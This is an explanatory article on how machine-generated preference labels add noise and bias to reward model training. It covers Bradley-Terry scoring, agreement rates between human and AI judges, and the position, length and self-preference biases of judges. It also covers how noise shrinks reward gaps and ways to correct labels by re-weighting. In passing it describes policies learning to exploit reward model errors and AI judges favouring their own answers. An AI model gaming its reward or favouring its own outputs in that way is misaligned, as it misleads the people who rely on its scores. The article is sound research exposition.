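# Label noise from machine-generated preferences in reward model training, and its correction by importance re-weighting

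## How does a reward model learn from machine-made preference labels?

Developers train chat assistants in stages. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then learns from example answers that people have written, and later learns from judgements about which of two answers is better. Each recorded judgement is a preference label. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to many preference labels so that it gives any response a single number, the reward, which is higher for responses people would like more. At first the labels came from paid human annotators. Many now come from language models because machine labels are much cheaper, but some of those labels differ from the choice a person would have made. Statisticians call such errors label noise. Importance re-weighting, an old remedy, gives each training example a weight so that the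 weighted average over the faulty data equals the plain average over correct data.

### From a comparison to a score

Each comparison starts with a prompt x and two responses to it, y₁ and y₂. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The label l records only that choice, not a score or a reason. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

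To turn choices into scores, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward r(x, y) and that the probability of a preference depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

Pr(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here σ is the logistic function. A reward difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Adding ten to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, so a reward of 4.2 is meaningful only in comparison with another reward.

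Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices probable. If y₊ is the response that the label marks as better and y₋ the other one, the loss on that pair is

L = −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)).

Suppose the reward model already scores one response a point above the other. If the label marks that response as better, the loss is 0.31. If the label marks the other response as better, the loss is 1.31, and training then closes or reverses the gap even if the label is wrong, because the loss formula has no term for whether the label is correct.

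To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer, which outputs words, with a "scalar head" that computes one weighted sum of the model's internal features (4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B). If the features are fixed, training is a logistic regression on feature differences, as Liu and colleagues note. In practice, gradient descent adjusts the rest of the network too. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares generated websites, still trains its reward model with a scalar head and the standard Bradley-Terry loss.

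The finished reward model has two main uses. One is reinforcement learning, in which the assistant (the "policy", π) generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual objective is the expected reward minus τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy and its starting model, which measures how much the two differ. Without that penalty, the policy can learn to produce responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. The other use is best-of-n selection, which samples n responses, scores them all and keeps the top one. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) describes a variant that fine-tunes the model on the selected responses. Both uses favor the highest-scoring responses, so their results depend on where the reward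 model's errors lie.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry loss but replaces the reward r(x, y) with τ times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability of the response to the starting model's.

### What changes when a machine does the labelling

The risk of a reward model is its expected loss over some distribution of prompts, response pairs and labels. Developers don't have the whole distribution, so they train the model to minimise the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the N examples they have collected. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (Liu and Tao, 2014) defines both risks for ordinary classification, where the same reasoning applies. As N grows, the empirical risk converges to the risk under the distribution that produced the sample. If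 a machine produced the labels, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the risk under the machine's labels, which is not the risk developers want to minimise.

The wanted quantity is the human-labelled risk, also called the clean risk. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *RMBoost*, write the distribution behind it as a product:

Pr∗(x, y₁, y₂, l) = Pr(x) Pr(y₁|x) Pr(y₂|x) Pr∗(l|x, y₁, y₂).

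Read from left to right, this is the order of events. A prompt arrives, a language model produces a first response and then, independently, a second, and a human picks one. (If two different models write the responses, the third factor changes accordingly.) Now hand the same pairs to a machine. With Pr′ for the noisy distribution,

Pr′(x, y₁, y₂, l) = Pr(x) Pr(y₁|x) Pr(y₂|x) Pr′(l|x, y₁, y₂).

Only the last factor differs between the two distributions, so the first three cancel in their ratio. This leaves the ratio of the two label probabilities for the same pair.

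The response factors cancel only if the human and machine labels cover the same pairs, or at least pairs from the same source. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) allows for the common case in which the human labels come from an older public dataset with responses from a different model. The response factors then differ too and need their own correction.

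Papers make different assumptions about how Pr′ relates to Pr∗. Shen and colleagues assume that a clean label exists and that the machine reports it through a noisy channel Q, which gives the probability of each reported label for each clean one. If 80% of human labels favour y₁ and the channel reverses one label in ten, the machine favours y₁ with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. This Q depends only on the clean label, not on the prompt or the responses, so it cannot represent a machine that makes mistakes mainly on long answers. Xia and colleagues give the machine its own preference probability for every pair and assume no particular link to the human one, which is more realistic but harder to estimate.

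Even "clean" human labels vary, because Pr∗ is a probability and people disagree. If 70 people in 100 prefer the first response, a clean label will favor the second 30% of the time without anybody having made a mistake. A machine that always picked the first response would agree with the majority but have the wrong distribution. Re-weighting also can't determine whose preferences the reward model should learn. Liu and colleagues stress that annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, and that someone has to decide whether the target is an average taste, the taste of a subgroup or something else.

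### How a language model produces a label

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), the prompt for the labelling model, or judge, contains instructions, optionally some worked examples, and then the conversation with the two candidate responses. It ends with a phrase such as "Preferred Response=". The judge doesn't have to write an answer, because the researchers take the probabilities it gives to "1" and "2" as the next token (a word or piece of a word) and rescale them to add up to one.

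Judges can favour a response because of its position in the pair. Lee and colleagues therefore ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. If a judge gives a response 0.9 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the label is 0.6. *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, which came three years later, also runs its language-model judge on each pair in both orders.

The judge's 0.6 can be used as a hard or a soft label. A hard label rounds it to "the first is better". A soft label keeps the number, so the loss is 0.6 times the loss for preferring the first response plus 0.4 times the loss for preferring the second. With a hard label, a single pair has no optimal reward gap, because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. With the soft label, the loss is lowest where σ of the gap equals 0.6, at a gap of about 0.41. Soft labels therefore carry the judge's uncertainty into the reward model,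 which is useful if that uncertainty is well calibrated.

When a judge model reasons before it answers, its probabilities are often poor estimates of what people would choose. The written reasoning tends to end by naming a winner, which pushes that winner's probability close to 1. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) clamped the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which turns a 0.99 into a 0.6 and reduces the implied reward gap from 4.6 to 0.41. They report better and more robust behaviour from the trained assistant. They chose the range by trial and error (20% to 80% helped less), so a clamped label is hard to interpret as an estimate of what people would choose.

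When a judge's probabilities are unavailable, Xia and colleagues repeat the comparison several times and use the share of wins instead. A judge can also grade responses one at a time. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) mostly does this, because pairwise comparison becomes computationally demanding during reinforcement learning. Eight responses to a prompt need only eight grades, but comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons.

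### Where the practice came from

Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 project, was the first to train a reward model on machine preferences about harmlessness at scale. The judge, a language model, was given a multiple-choice question with the two responses as options (A) and (B). Each question used one of 16 written principles drawn at random, such as "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" The judge's answers supplied 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, while people supplied another 135,296 for helpfulness, so the reward model learned from a mixture of machine and human preferences. When the judge answered without reasoning first, Bai and colleagues found that soft labels, which keep the judge's probabilities, worked much better than hard ones. They attributed this to the probabilities being fairly well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers given a probability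 of 70% were right.

That project did not directly compare machine labels with human ones, but Lee and colleagues at Google did so the next year. They trained one reward model on machine labels and another on the original human labels, then trained a policy against each. Human evaluators preferred the machine-labelled policy to a baseline without reinforcement learning in 71% of summarization comparisons, and the human-labelled policy in 73%. For helpful dialogue the rates were 63% and 64%, and neither difference was statistically significant. The machine-labelled policy gave harmless responses 88% of the time, against 76% for the human-labelled policy. The researchers estimated that machine labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling. These results did a lot to make the method respectable. However, they are for finished policies, and two policies can perform equally well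 even if the labels used to train them disagreed on many pairs.

Training with machine-made preference labels is usually called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes it from reinforcement learning from human feedback only by the source of the feedback, and the rest of the pipeline can stay the same. The online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not the statisticians' survey of the same name) lists preference data from stronger models as a common use of synthetic data in post-training.

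*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), for example, uses Qwen 3 235B, a large openly available model, as its judge, and trains both Bradley-Terry reward models and DPO policies on the resulting data. The researchers also tried a specialised reward model as the labeller. It scored higher than their judge on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, but the assistants they trained on its labels were significantly worse, and they dropped it. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of good labels. Published research like this documents machine labelling as a routine method, but it doesn't show what share of the labels behind a given commercial assistant came from a machine.

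### Kinds of noise

A flip rate, ε, is the probability that a label is the reverse of the clean one. Any correction depends on which factors ε varies with.

Under symmetric noise, every label has the same probability of being flipped. An annotator who clicks the wrong button once in twenty comparisons, whatever is on the screen, produces this kind of noise.

Label-dependent noise has two flip rates, meaning the rates at which labels are wrong, one for pairs where the first response is better and one for pairs where the second is. For example, a labeller that favours the first response makes few errors when that response is better and many when it is worse. This kind of noise is fairly easy to handle in preference data. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, point out that swapping the two responses and reversing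 the label leaves the loss unchanged, so one can shuffle positions at random. After shuffling, both labels have the same average flip rate. In their example, the first response is better in 80% of pairs, and those labels never flip, while the rest flip half the time. The flip rate after shuffling is therefore 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for both labels.

Shuffling the responses removes an annotator's preference for a position, but not a preference for a particular model. In one of the paper's own examples, an annotator always favours GPT-4's answers over those of an older model. That preference follows GPT-4's response to its new position, so the flipped labels still fall on the pairs where GPT-4 did worse.

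Label noise is instance-dependent when the flip rate is a function ε(x, y₁, y₂) of the prompt and the responses. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models human errors in this way, with a flip probability that depends on the content and on the relation between the two responses. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer response is right whenever that response is better, and all its errors favour length. Errors that favour one feature in this way produce systematic bias, which more labels from the same judge will only reinforce.

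### A warning about β

The re-weighting factor β is the noisy probability of a label divided by its clean probability. It is the weight that training on machine labels implicitly gives to clean data. The correction weight w is the inverse, 1/β. Weighting a machine-labelled example by w makes it count correctly towards the human-labelled risk. In the earlier example, where people favour y₁ with probability 0.8 and the machine with 0.74, a label for y₁ has β = 0.925 and w = 1.08, while a label for y₂ has β = 1.3 and w = 0.77. τ is the strength of the Kullback-Leibler penalty.

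The literature uses β for all three. Shen's β is the reciprocal of Liu-Tao's, but their formulas look alike, so copying a weight from one paper into the other's derivation makes the bias worse.

| Work | What its β means | Symbol from here on |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | noisy probability over clean | β |
| Liu and Tao | clean probability over noisy | w |
| Xia and colleagues | strength of the Kullback-Leibler penalty | τ |
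| Nishimori and colleagues | strength of the Kullback-Leibler penalty | τ |
| Liu and colleagues | the same penalty in DPO; elsewhere, an annotator's reliability | τ; none |

The letter w can also be confusing, because Xia and colleagues use it for a ratio between the models that wrote the responses. This ratio corrects for a change in the pairs but leaves the labels as they are.

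## How do machine labels differ from human labels?

Both β and w compare the machine's probability of a label with the human probability, so estimating them starts with pairs that both people and machines have labelled. Researchers usually summarize these pairs by the agreement rate, the share on which the two labels match. In recent tests it mostly falls between 70% and 85%, roughly the rate at which two people agree.

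### Agreement rates, machine and human

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language-model judges from nine providers. Newer judges are much better at finding the correct answer but hardly better at predicting an expert's preference. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons in which human experts chose between two answers, the judges matched 79% to 85% of the experts' choices, excluding ties. GPT-4o, released in 2024, reached 83.2%, and GPT-5.4, released almost two years later, reached 83.6%. On JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct, the same two models scored 66.7% and 81.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4%.

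Disagreement among experts probably limits how closely a machine judge can agree with them, since no judge can match every expert when the experts contradict each other. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional-support chatbots, cites the human-human agreement measured for MT-Bench, which was about 81% without ties and 63% with them.

Three smaller tests also compared the two kinds of agreement. In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), two people and a judge labeled the same 50 pairs for each of two tasks. *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data, used 300 pairs. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked people and a judge which of two arguments was more persuasive.

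| Task | Two people agree | Machine agrees with people | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, without ties | 81% | 79–85% | *MindTailor*; Norman and colleagues |
| Helpfulness | 80% | 72% and 76% | Banerjee and colleagues |
| Summaries | 60% | 78% and 66% | Banerjee and colleagues |
| Varied prompts | nearly 80% | about 80–90% | *TaP* |
| Persuasiveness | 56% | 72%, with the majority | *STATe-of-Thoughts* |

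With only 50 pairs, each of Banerjee's rates is uncertain by about 12 points either way, so most of the differences there could be due to chance. The last row's figures are not directly comparable, because the machine's 72% is agreement with a majority vote, while the human 56% is agreement between individuals. If opinion split the same way on every pair, 56% agreement would mean a split of about 67 to 33, so one person would side with the majority about 67% of the time, and the machine's lead would be about 5 points instead of 16.

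Agreement falls when annotators can declare a tie. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human labels on 2,205 pairs in seven languages, with separate labels for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched 68.8% of the human labels. Always choosing the most common label would have matched 66.0%, partly because the annotators saw no difference in safety in 94.6% of pairs. The judges declared ties far less often than the annotators did.

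Cohen's κ corrects for matches that would occur by chance. It equals (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance from how often each labeller uses each label. A κ of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. The five best judges in PRIMEAPE had a κ of only 0.28 with people. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 84.9% agreement but a κ of 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, but that explains only part of it, since 84.9% agreement on two equally common labels gives a κ of 0.70. Ties probably explain the rest, because the percentage excludes them and κ apparently includes them.

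The rate also depends on how close the two candidates are, so a single rate for a whole dataset does not describe every pair equally well. In *SABER-Math* (2026), a judge of mathematical search results agreed with people on 78% of pairs, and on 86% of those whose candidates were far apart in the final ranking. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), language models guided by human labels matched the original annotators on 87% of uncontroversial pairs and 77% of potentially controversial ones.

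### Why a disagreement rate is not a flip rate

Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability 0.8, and a machine draws its labels from the same distribution. A person and the machine both choose A with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both choose B with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they agree on only 68% of such pairs, the same rate as two people drawn from the same population. β and w are still 1 for both labels, so the machine's labels need no correction.

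Treating that 32% as a flip rate would damage good labels. If people choose A with probability p and flips occur at rate ε, the machine chooses A with probability q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε. Solving for p gives p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). With q = 0.8 and ε = 0.32, the corrected human probability is 1.33, which is impossible.

High agreement can be just as misleading. A machine that always picks A agrees with people on 80% of these pairs, 12 points more than the perfect imitator. In general, the agreement rate on a pair is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which increases when a machine exaggerates the majority preference. Xia and colleagues therefore define machine labels as biased wherever q differs from p.

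### Published noise rates

Several papers give noise rates for well-known preference datasets, but they don't all measure the same thing. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects rates from earlier work and counts a label as noisy if it disagrees with a ground truth, such as an expert's choice. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) runs Cleanlab, a program that uses a classifier's predictions to flag improbable labels.

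| Dataset | Labels from | "Noise rate" | What the rate counts | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | people | 19–37% | disagreement with a reference label | Gao and colleagues |
| MT-Bench | language models | 15–34% | disagreement with a reference label | Gao and colleagues |
| TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) | language models | 22% | disagreement with a reference label | Gao and colleagues |
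| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data) | language models | about 30% | disagreement with a reference label | Gao and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF | people | 39.0% | labels flagged by Cleanlab | Pan and colleagues |
| SHP (preferences taken from Reddit) | people | 47.8% | labels flagged by Cleanlab | Pan and colleagues |
| HelpSteer | people | 3.6% | labels flagged by Cleanlab | Pan and colleagues |
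| UltraFeedback | a language model | 6.1% | labels flagged by Cleanlab | Pan and colleagues |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and a language model | 1.4% | labels flagged by Cleanlab | Pan and colleagues |

The 19–37% figure for people on MT-Bench matches the rate at which they disagree with each other. They agree 81% of the time without ties, which leaves 19%, and 63% with ties, which leaves 37%. These disagreements include both mistakes and ordinary differences of opinion.

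Cleanlab's estimated error rates depend on how predictable the labels are, so UltraFeedback's 6.1% doesn't show that its machine labels are closer to human preferences than HH-RLHF's human labels are. A judge that always favours long answers is easy to predict, and a classifier trained on its labels can learn that bias instead of flagging it. Pan and colleagues also treat each response as a separate sample, which gives HH-RLHF 321,600 samples from 160,800 pairs. A poor response that was correctly preferred to a worse one can then look like a labelling error.

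### When machines reverse half the labels

The largest disagreement comes from an experiment in which researchers relabelled 5,000 pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF with two Llama 3.1 models, which served as teachers for a smaller model. The 8-billion-parameter teacher reversed 53.3% of the human preferences and the 70-billion-parameter one reversed 53.9%. Random labelling would have reversed 50%, give or take about 1.4 points, so the teachers' labels matched the human ones slightly less often than chance.

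The dataset can't fully explain the disagreement. A small model that the same researchers trained on 5,000 human-labelled pairs predicted about 65% of the labels of new pairs, which it couldn't have done if the human labels were random. Other language models have also disagreed with HH-RLHF's labels far less often than the teachers did, on about 30% of pairs in Gao's table. A more likely cause is how the researchers obtained the teachers' labels. They compared how probable each response was under the teacher model, and a response can be probable because of its wording without being harmless. The larger teacher did no better than the smaller one, which also suggests that the problem wasn't a lack of ability.

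Still, machine preferences consistently differ from the annotators' on many HH-RLHF pairs. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4-turbo to tag the dataset's dialogues for features such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and inferred from the tags which response GPT-4-turbo preferred. It then compared two open reward models, one trained without HH-RLHF and one trained with it. The second model still gave a higher score to the response the annotators had rejected in 26% of pairs.

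GPT-4-turbo tended to disagree with the human labels on the same pairs as the reward models did. It matched the human label on 86% of the pairs that both reward models ranked correctly, but on only 34% of those that both ranked wrongly. Its agreement over the whole dataset was roughly 70%. Independent random errors would not produce this overlap. Either the human labels on those pairs are often mistaken or the models share a bias, and one human label per pair is not enough to tell which. Revel and colleagues suggest that the models share an interpretation of helpfulness and harmlessness, and attribute part of the disagreement to noise in the dataset.

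Carelessness explains little of the disagreement among human annotators, according to *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024). In HH-RLHF pairs with low agreement, the paper attributed 28% of the disagreement to subjectivity, 29% to different criteria and 37% to different thresholds for the same criterion.

### Biases of machine judges

Position bias varies widely between judges. Norman and colleagues ran each pair in both orders and found that the first response's share of wins differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, so repeating the comparison in the same order would not have exposed its bias. In PRIMEAPE, only 65% of verdicts stayed the same when the responses were swapped. Running both orders cancels a judge's average preference for a position,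 but a verdict that reverses with the order is weak evidence of which response is better.

Evidence on length is less consistent. People often prefer longer responses too, so a judge's bias is how much more often it prefers them than people do. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges chose the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons and people in 60.2%. For overall quality, the gap was zero when the lengths differed by less than a quarter and 9.1 percentage points when one response was at least twice as long as the other. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long-form answers, GPT-4o disagreed with people on 419 pairs, and in 248 of them it chose a long answer over the concise one people preferred.

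Norman and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges (below 0.011). This is hard to reconcile with judges picking the longer response 65% of the time, though the two tests used different pairs and prompts. The results may differ partly because the bias varies by model. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested pairs in which one response was an expanded version of the other. On a scale where 0 means no preference, three judges favoured the longer version (+0.24 to +0.44), Claude slightly favoured the shorter one (−0.12), and GPT-4o was nearly neutral.

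Judges also tend to favour their own style. Of the twelve combinations of a judge and a related response model in PRIMEAPE, nine showed an excess preference of 5 to 11 points. The bias does not always extend to other models in the same family. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own responses by 10 points but marked down GPT-4's by 7. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a test on medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. Hiding the models' names does little to prevent this, since the bias appeared without names and shrank by only about 8% when the researchers showed them.

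Some apparent self-preference may be incompetence, since a judge that can't solve a problem may write a wrong answer and then fail to notice that it is wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares a judge's votes for its own wrong answers with its votes for wrong answers from an equally capable model. Familiar wording doesn't seem to fully explain self-preference either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares outputs that were similarly predictable to the judge. Among the most predictable outputs, the bias ratio, where 1 means no bias, was still 1.48 for coding but only 1.03 for health questions.

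Adding judges has limited benefit because they make many of the same mistakes. The five best judges in PRIMEAPE agreed more with each other (κ = 0.46) than with people (κ = 0.28), and on 8.9% of comparisons all five gave the same verdict, which contradicted the human label. Their majority vote did slightly worse than the best single judge. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, a vote among eight judges also did worse than a single judge, in this case a small one trained on human preferences.

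### Are people noisy and machines biased?

The online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the rule of thumb that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic data has the reverse. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) applies the same idea statistically to estimating how often one model beats another. The average of human labels is correct in expectation but varies a lot in small samples, while a machine's bias remains however large the sample is.

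Machine judges share errors, but an individual judge's labels have little noise, at least when the question stays the same. Banerjee and colleagues took 32 votes per pair from Qwen 3 32B, in random order, and a vote matched the judge's own majority 92% of the time for helpfulness and 88% for summaries. Changing the prompt can change which judge ranks first. Mikhailov and colleagues tried three prompts, and the same judge came first under all three in only 4 of 35 combinations of language and criterion.

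Human labels have low bias partly by definition. If the target is what people choose, an average of their choices has no bias, provided the annotators represent the people whose preferences matter. If the target is the quality of the responses, human labels may well be biased. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that pairwise comparisons tend to reward assertive responses. When PRIMEAPE's annotators had a preference, they chose response A 58% to 64% of the time on every criterion except safety. This could be a position bias or an effect of which models' responses came first. Re-weighting towards human labels would preserve any such biases.

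### What repeated human labels would add

Most of these comparisons have one human label per pair. If it favours B and the machine favours A, the annotator may have slipped, may hold a minority view or may have the majority on their side. A second label from another person, collected on many pairs, gives the human-human agreement rate H. Two independent machine labels per pair give the machine's agreement with itself, M. With C for the agreement between human and machine, expanding the squares gives

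average of (p − q)² = (H + M)/2 − C.

For the perfect imitator in the 68% example, all three rates are 0.68, so the gap is zero. For the machine that always picks A, the result is (0.68 + 1)/2 − 0.80 = 0.04, the square of the true gap of 0.2. The formula distinguishes a difference in preferences from ordinary variation, which C alone can't do. But it gives only the average size of the gap, not its direction or which pairs it occurs on.

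Estimating the gap on a particular pair takes many more labels. If 80% of people prefer A, the share observed among five annotators has a standard error of 0.18, nearly as large as the gap in the example. With 100 annotators, the standard error falls to 0.04. Repeated labels from the same person show how often people make mistakes or change their minds, while labels from different people also reflect differences in taste and values.

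## What do wrong labels do to a reward model?

A reward model trained on enough machine labels reproduces the machine's preferences, including its mistakes. Random mistakes mostly shrink the difference in reward between better and worse answers, but a consistent bias, such as favouring long answers, becomes part of the reward.

### Random flips weaken preferences

Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability p, and symmetric noise flips each label with probability ε. By the earlier formula for flipped labels, a noisy label favours A with probability

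p̃ = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

p̃ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

When ε is below ½, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive, so p̃ lies on the same side of ½ as p. Most noisy labels therefore still favour the response that most people prefer, but p̃ is closer to ½ than p is. With p = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, p̃ is 0.68.

In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between two responses equals the log-odds of the preference, ln(p/(1 − p)). In this example the log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0.75, so the model learns a gap just over half the correct size.

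Wrong labels shrink large reward gaps proportionally more than small ones. A small gap is multiplied by about 1 − 2ε, so with ε = 0.2 a gap of 0.1 becomes 0.06. At the same error rate, a fifth of the labels will favour B even if everybody prefers A, so the log-odds can't exceed ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, and a true gap of 10 becomes about 1.39.

### The shrunken gaps no longer add up

Because the shrinkage is uneven, no set of rewards can match all the noisy preferences. Suppose three responses, A, B and C, have true rewards of 4, 2 and 0. With ε = 0.2, the noise shrinks the gap between A and B from 2 to 0.99, and likewise the gap between B and C. In a Bradley-Terry model, the gap between A and C must be the sum of these two, 1.97, but the noise shrinks the true gap of 4 to 1.32.

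The reward model can't fit all three pairs exactly. If the data contain each pair equally often, the best fit puts a reward gap of 0.79 between neighbours and 1.58 between A and C. It then predicts that 69% of labels will favour A over B, when 73% do, and that 83% will favour A over C, when 79% do. Collecting more labels won't remove these errors, because they come from the form of the model.

The compromise keeps the three responses in the right order, but when the comparisons are uneven, noise can reverse the order of two responses that the data never compare. Suppose a fourth response, D, has a true reward of 3.8, and the data compare only A with C, D with B, and B with C. With noisy labels, the reward model scores A 1.32 above C. The noise also shrinks the gap between D and B from 1.8 to 0.92, and the gap between B and C to 0.99, which puts D 1.91 above C. The reward model therefore ranks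 D above A, although A is better and most labels on every compared pair favour the better response. A neural reward model scores responses by features they share, so it won't follow such chains exactly. But symmetric noise is certain to preserve only the order within each compared pair, not the whole ranking.

### A consistent bias reverses preferences

In the simplest case of length bias, every response is either long or short, and a judge comparing one of each adds 1.0 to the human log-odds in favour of the long response. Suppose the human log-odds for the long response are −0.5 on one pair, so people choose it 38% of the time. The judge's log-odds are then +0.5, and it chooses the long response 62% of the time. The bias reverses the majority preference in this way on every pair where people choose the long response between 27% and 50% of the time. Outside that range, the judge still favours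 the response that most people prefer, but by a different margin.

Unlike symmetric noise, this bias fits the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The judge's preferences are those of a labeller whose reward is the human reward plus 1.0 for every long response, so the reward gap between responses A and C always equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. (With three or more lengths, a fixed bonus of 1.0 for the longer response in each pair would break this rule, but a bonus proportional to length would not.) A reward model can therefore learn the biased reward exactly and achieve the lowest possible loss on the machine labels.

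Testing the reward model on human labels would reveal the problem, but testing it on held-out machine labels won't, because they have the same bias as the training labels. On the example pair, the biased reward has an expected loss of 0.785 on human labels, which is worse than the 0.693 a model would get by giving both responses the same score.

Collecting more machine labels reduces the random error in the estimate but not its bias. For the example pair, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is about 0.21 with 100 independent labels and about 0.02 with 10,000. Both estimates centre on +0.5, which is 1.0 away from the human value.

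This situation and symmetric noise can produce the same average flip rate across a dataset. Pan and colleagues prove that the expected training loss on an input is (1 − ρ) times the loss on the true label plus ρ times the loss on a wrong one, where ρ is the flip rate for that input. They work with scores for single responses, but the same holds for pairs. If one response is always better, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when σ of the score gap equals 1 − ρ. A flip rate of 30% gives a gap of 0.85 in favour of the better response, and a flip rate of 60% gives a gap of 0.41 in favour of the worse one.

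Two datasets can both have 20% of their labels wrong but affect a reward model differently. In the first, every label has a 20% chance of being wrong, so the better response in each pair is still more likely to be labeled as preferred. In the second, the labels are always right on 80% of pairs and always wrong on the other 20%, perhaps because the labeler favors longer responses and the shorter one is better in those pairs. A model trained on the second dataset can learn to rank those 20% of pairs wrongly.

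### How a reward model memorises wrong labels

The calculations so far assume that the model learns from the average of many labels. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so the model has to average over pairs that resemble each other. Among 100 similar pairs with p = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, about 68 labels will favour the kind of response that most people prefer, and 32 the other kind. A model that treats the pairs alike learns the gap of 0.75 calculated above.

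A large neural network can also tell the 100 pairs apart. It can then reduce its training loss further by memorising the labels, learning a large positive gap on the 68 pairs and a large negative gap on the 32. Only about half of those 32 labels are flips. The other half are genuine minority choices, so memorisation can damage a reward model even when all the labels come from careful people.

The loss function encourages memorisation late in training. A label's effect on the reward gap is proportional to the probability the model gives the opposite label. If the model favours A by a gap of 2, a label for A has an effect of 0.12 and a label for B has an effect of 0.88. As the model learns the general pattern, labels that follow it therefore contribute less, and labels that contradict it make up a growing share of each update. Repeated passes over the same data give the model more chances to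 memorise the contradictory labels.

Direct evidence of memorisation in reward models is limited. Pan and colleagues argue that reward models memorise noise under standard training. They flipped training labels in three datasets and trained small networks on fixed language-model features for up to 600 passes over the data, stopping early if progress stalled. On the unmodified test labels of PKU-SafeRLHF, standard training had a mean squared error of 0.089, compared with 0.057 for their method, which excludes suspicious labels. The difference shows that the flipped labels did harm, but the cause could have been shrinkage or learned bias rather than memorisation. A direct test would check whether the network reproduces the flipped labels.

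Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a test in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for five passes over HelpSteer2, a dataset of human preferences on a seven-point scale. When they replaced every label with a random one, the model barely improved even on its own training data, so it had not memorised the random labels. With the original labels, a model of the same size predicted the exact point on the scale for 60% of the training examples but only 30% of the test examples. A gap that large suggests the model had fitted some details of individual training labels.

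Stopping training early can limit memorisation, but it does little to prevent systematic bias. A rule such as "longer is better" applies to many pairs, so a model can learn it early, along with the genuine preferences.

### Experiments with added noise

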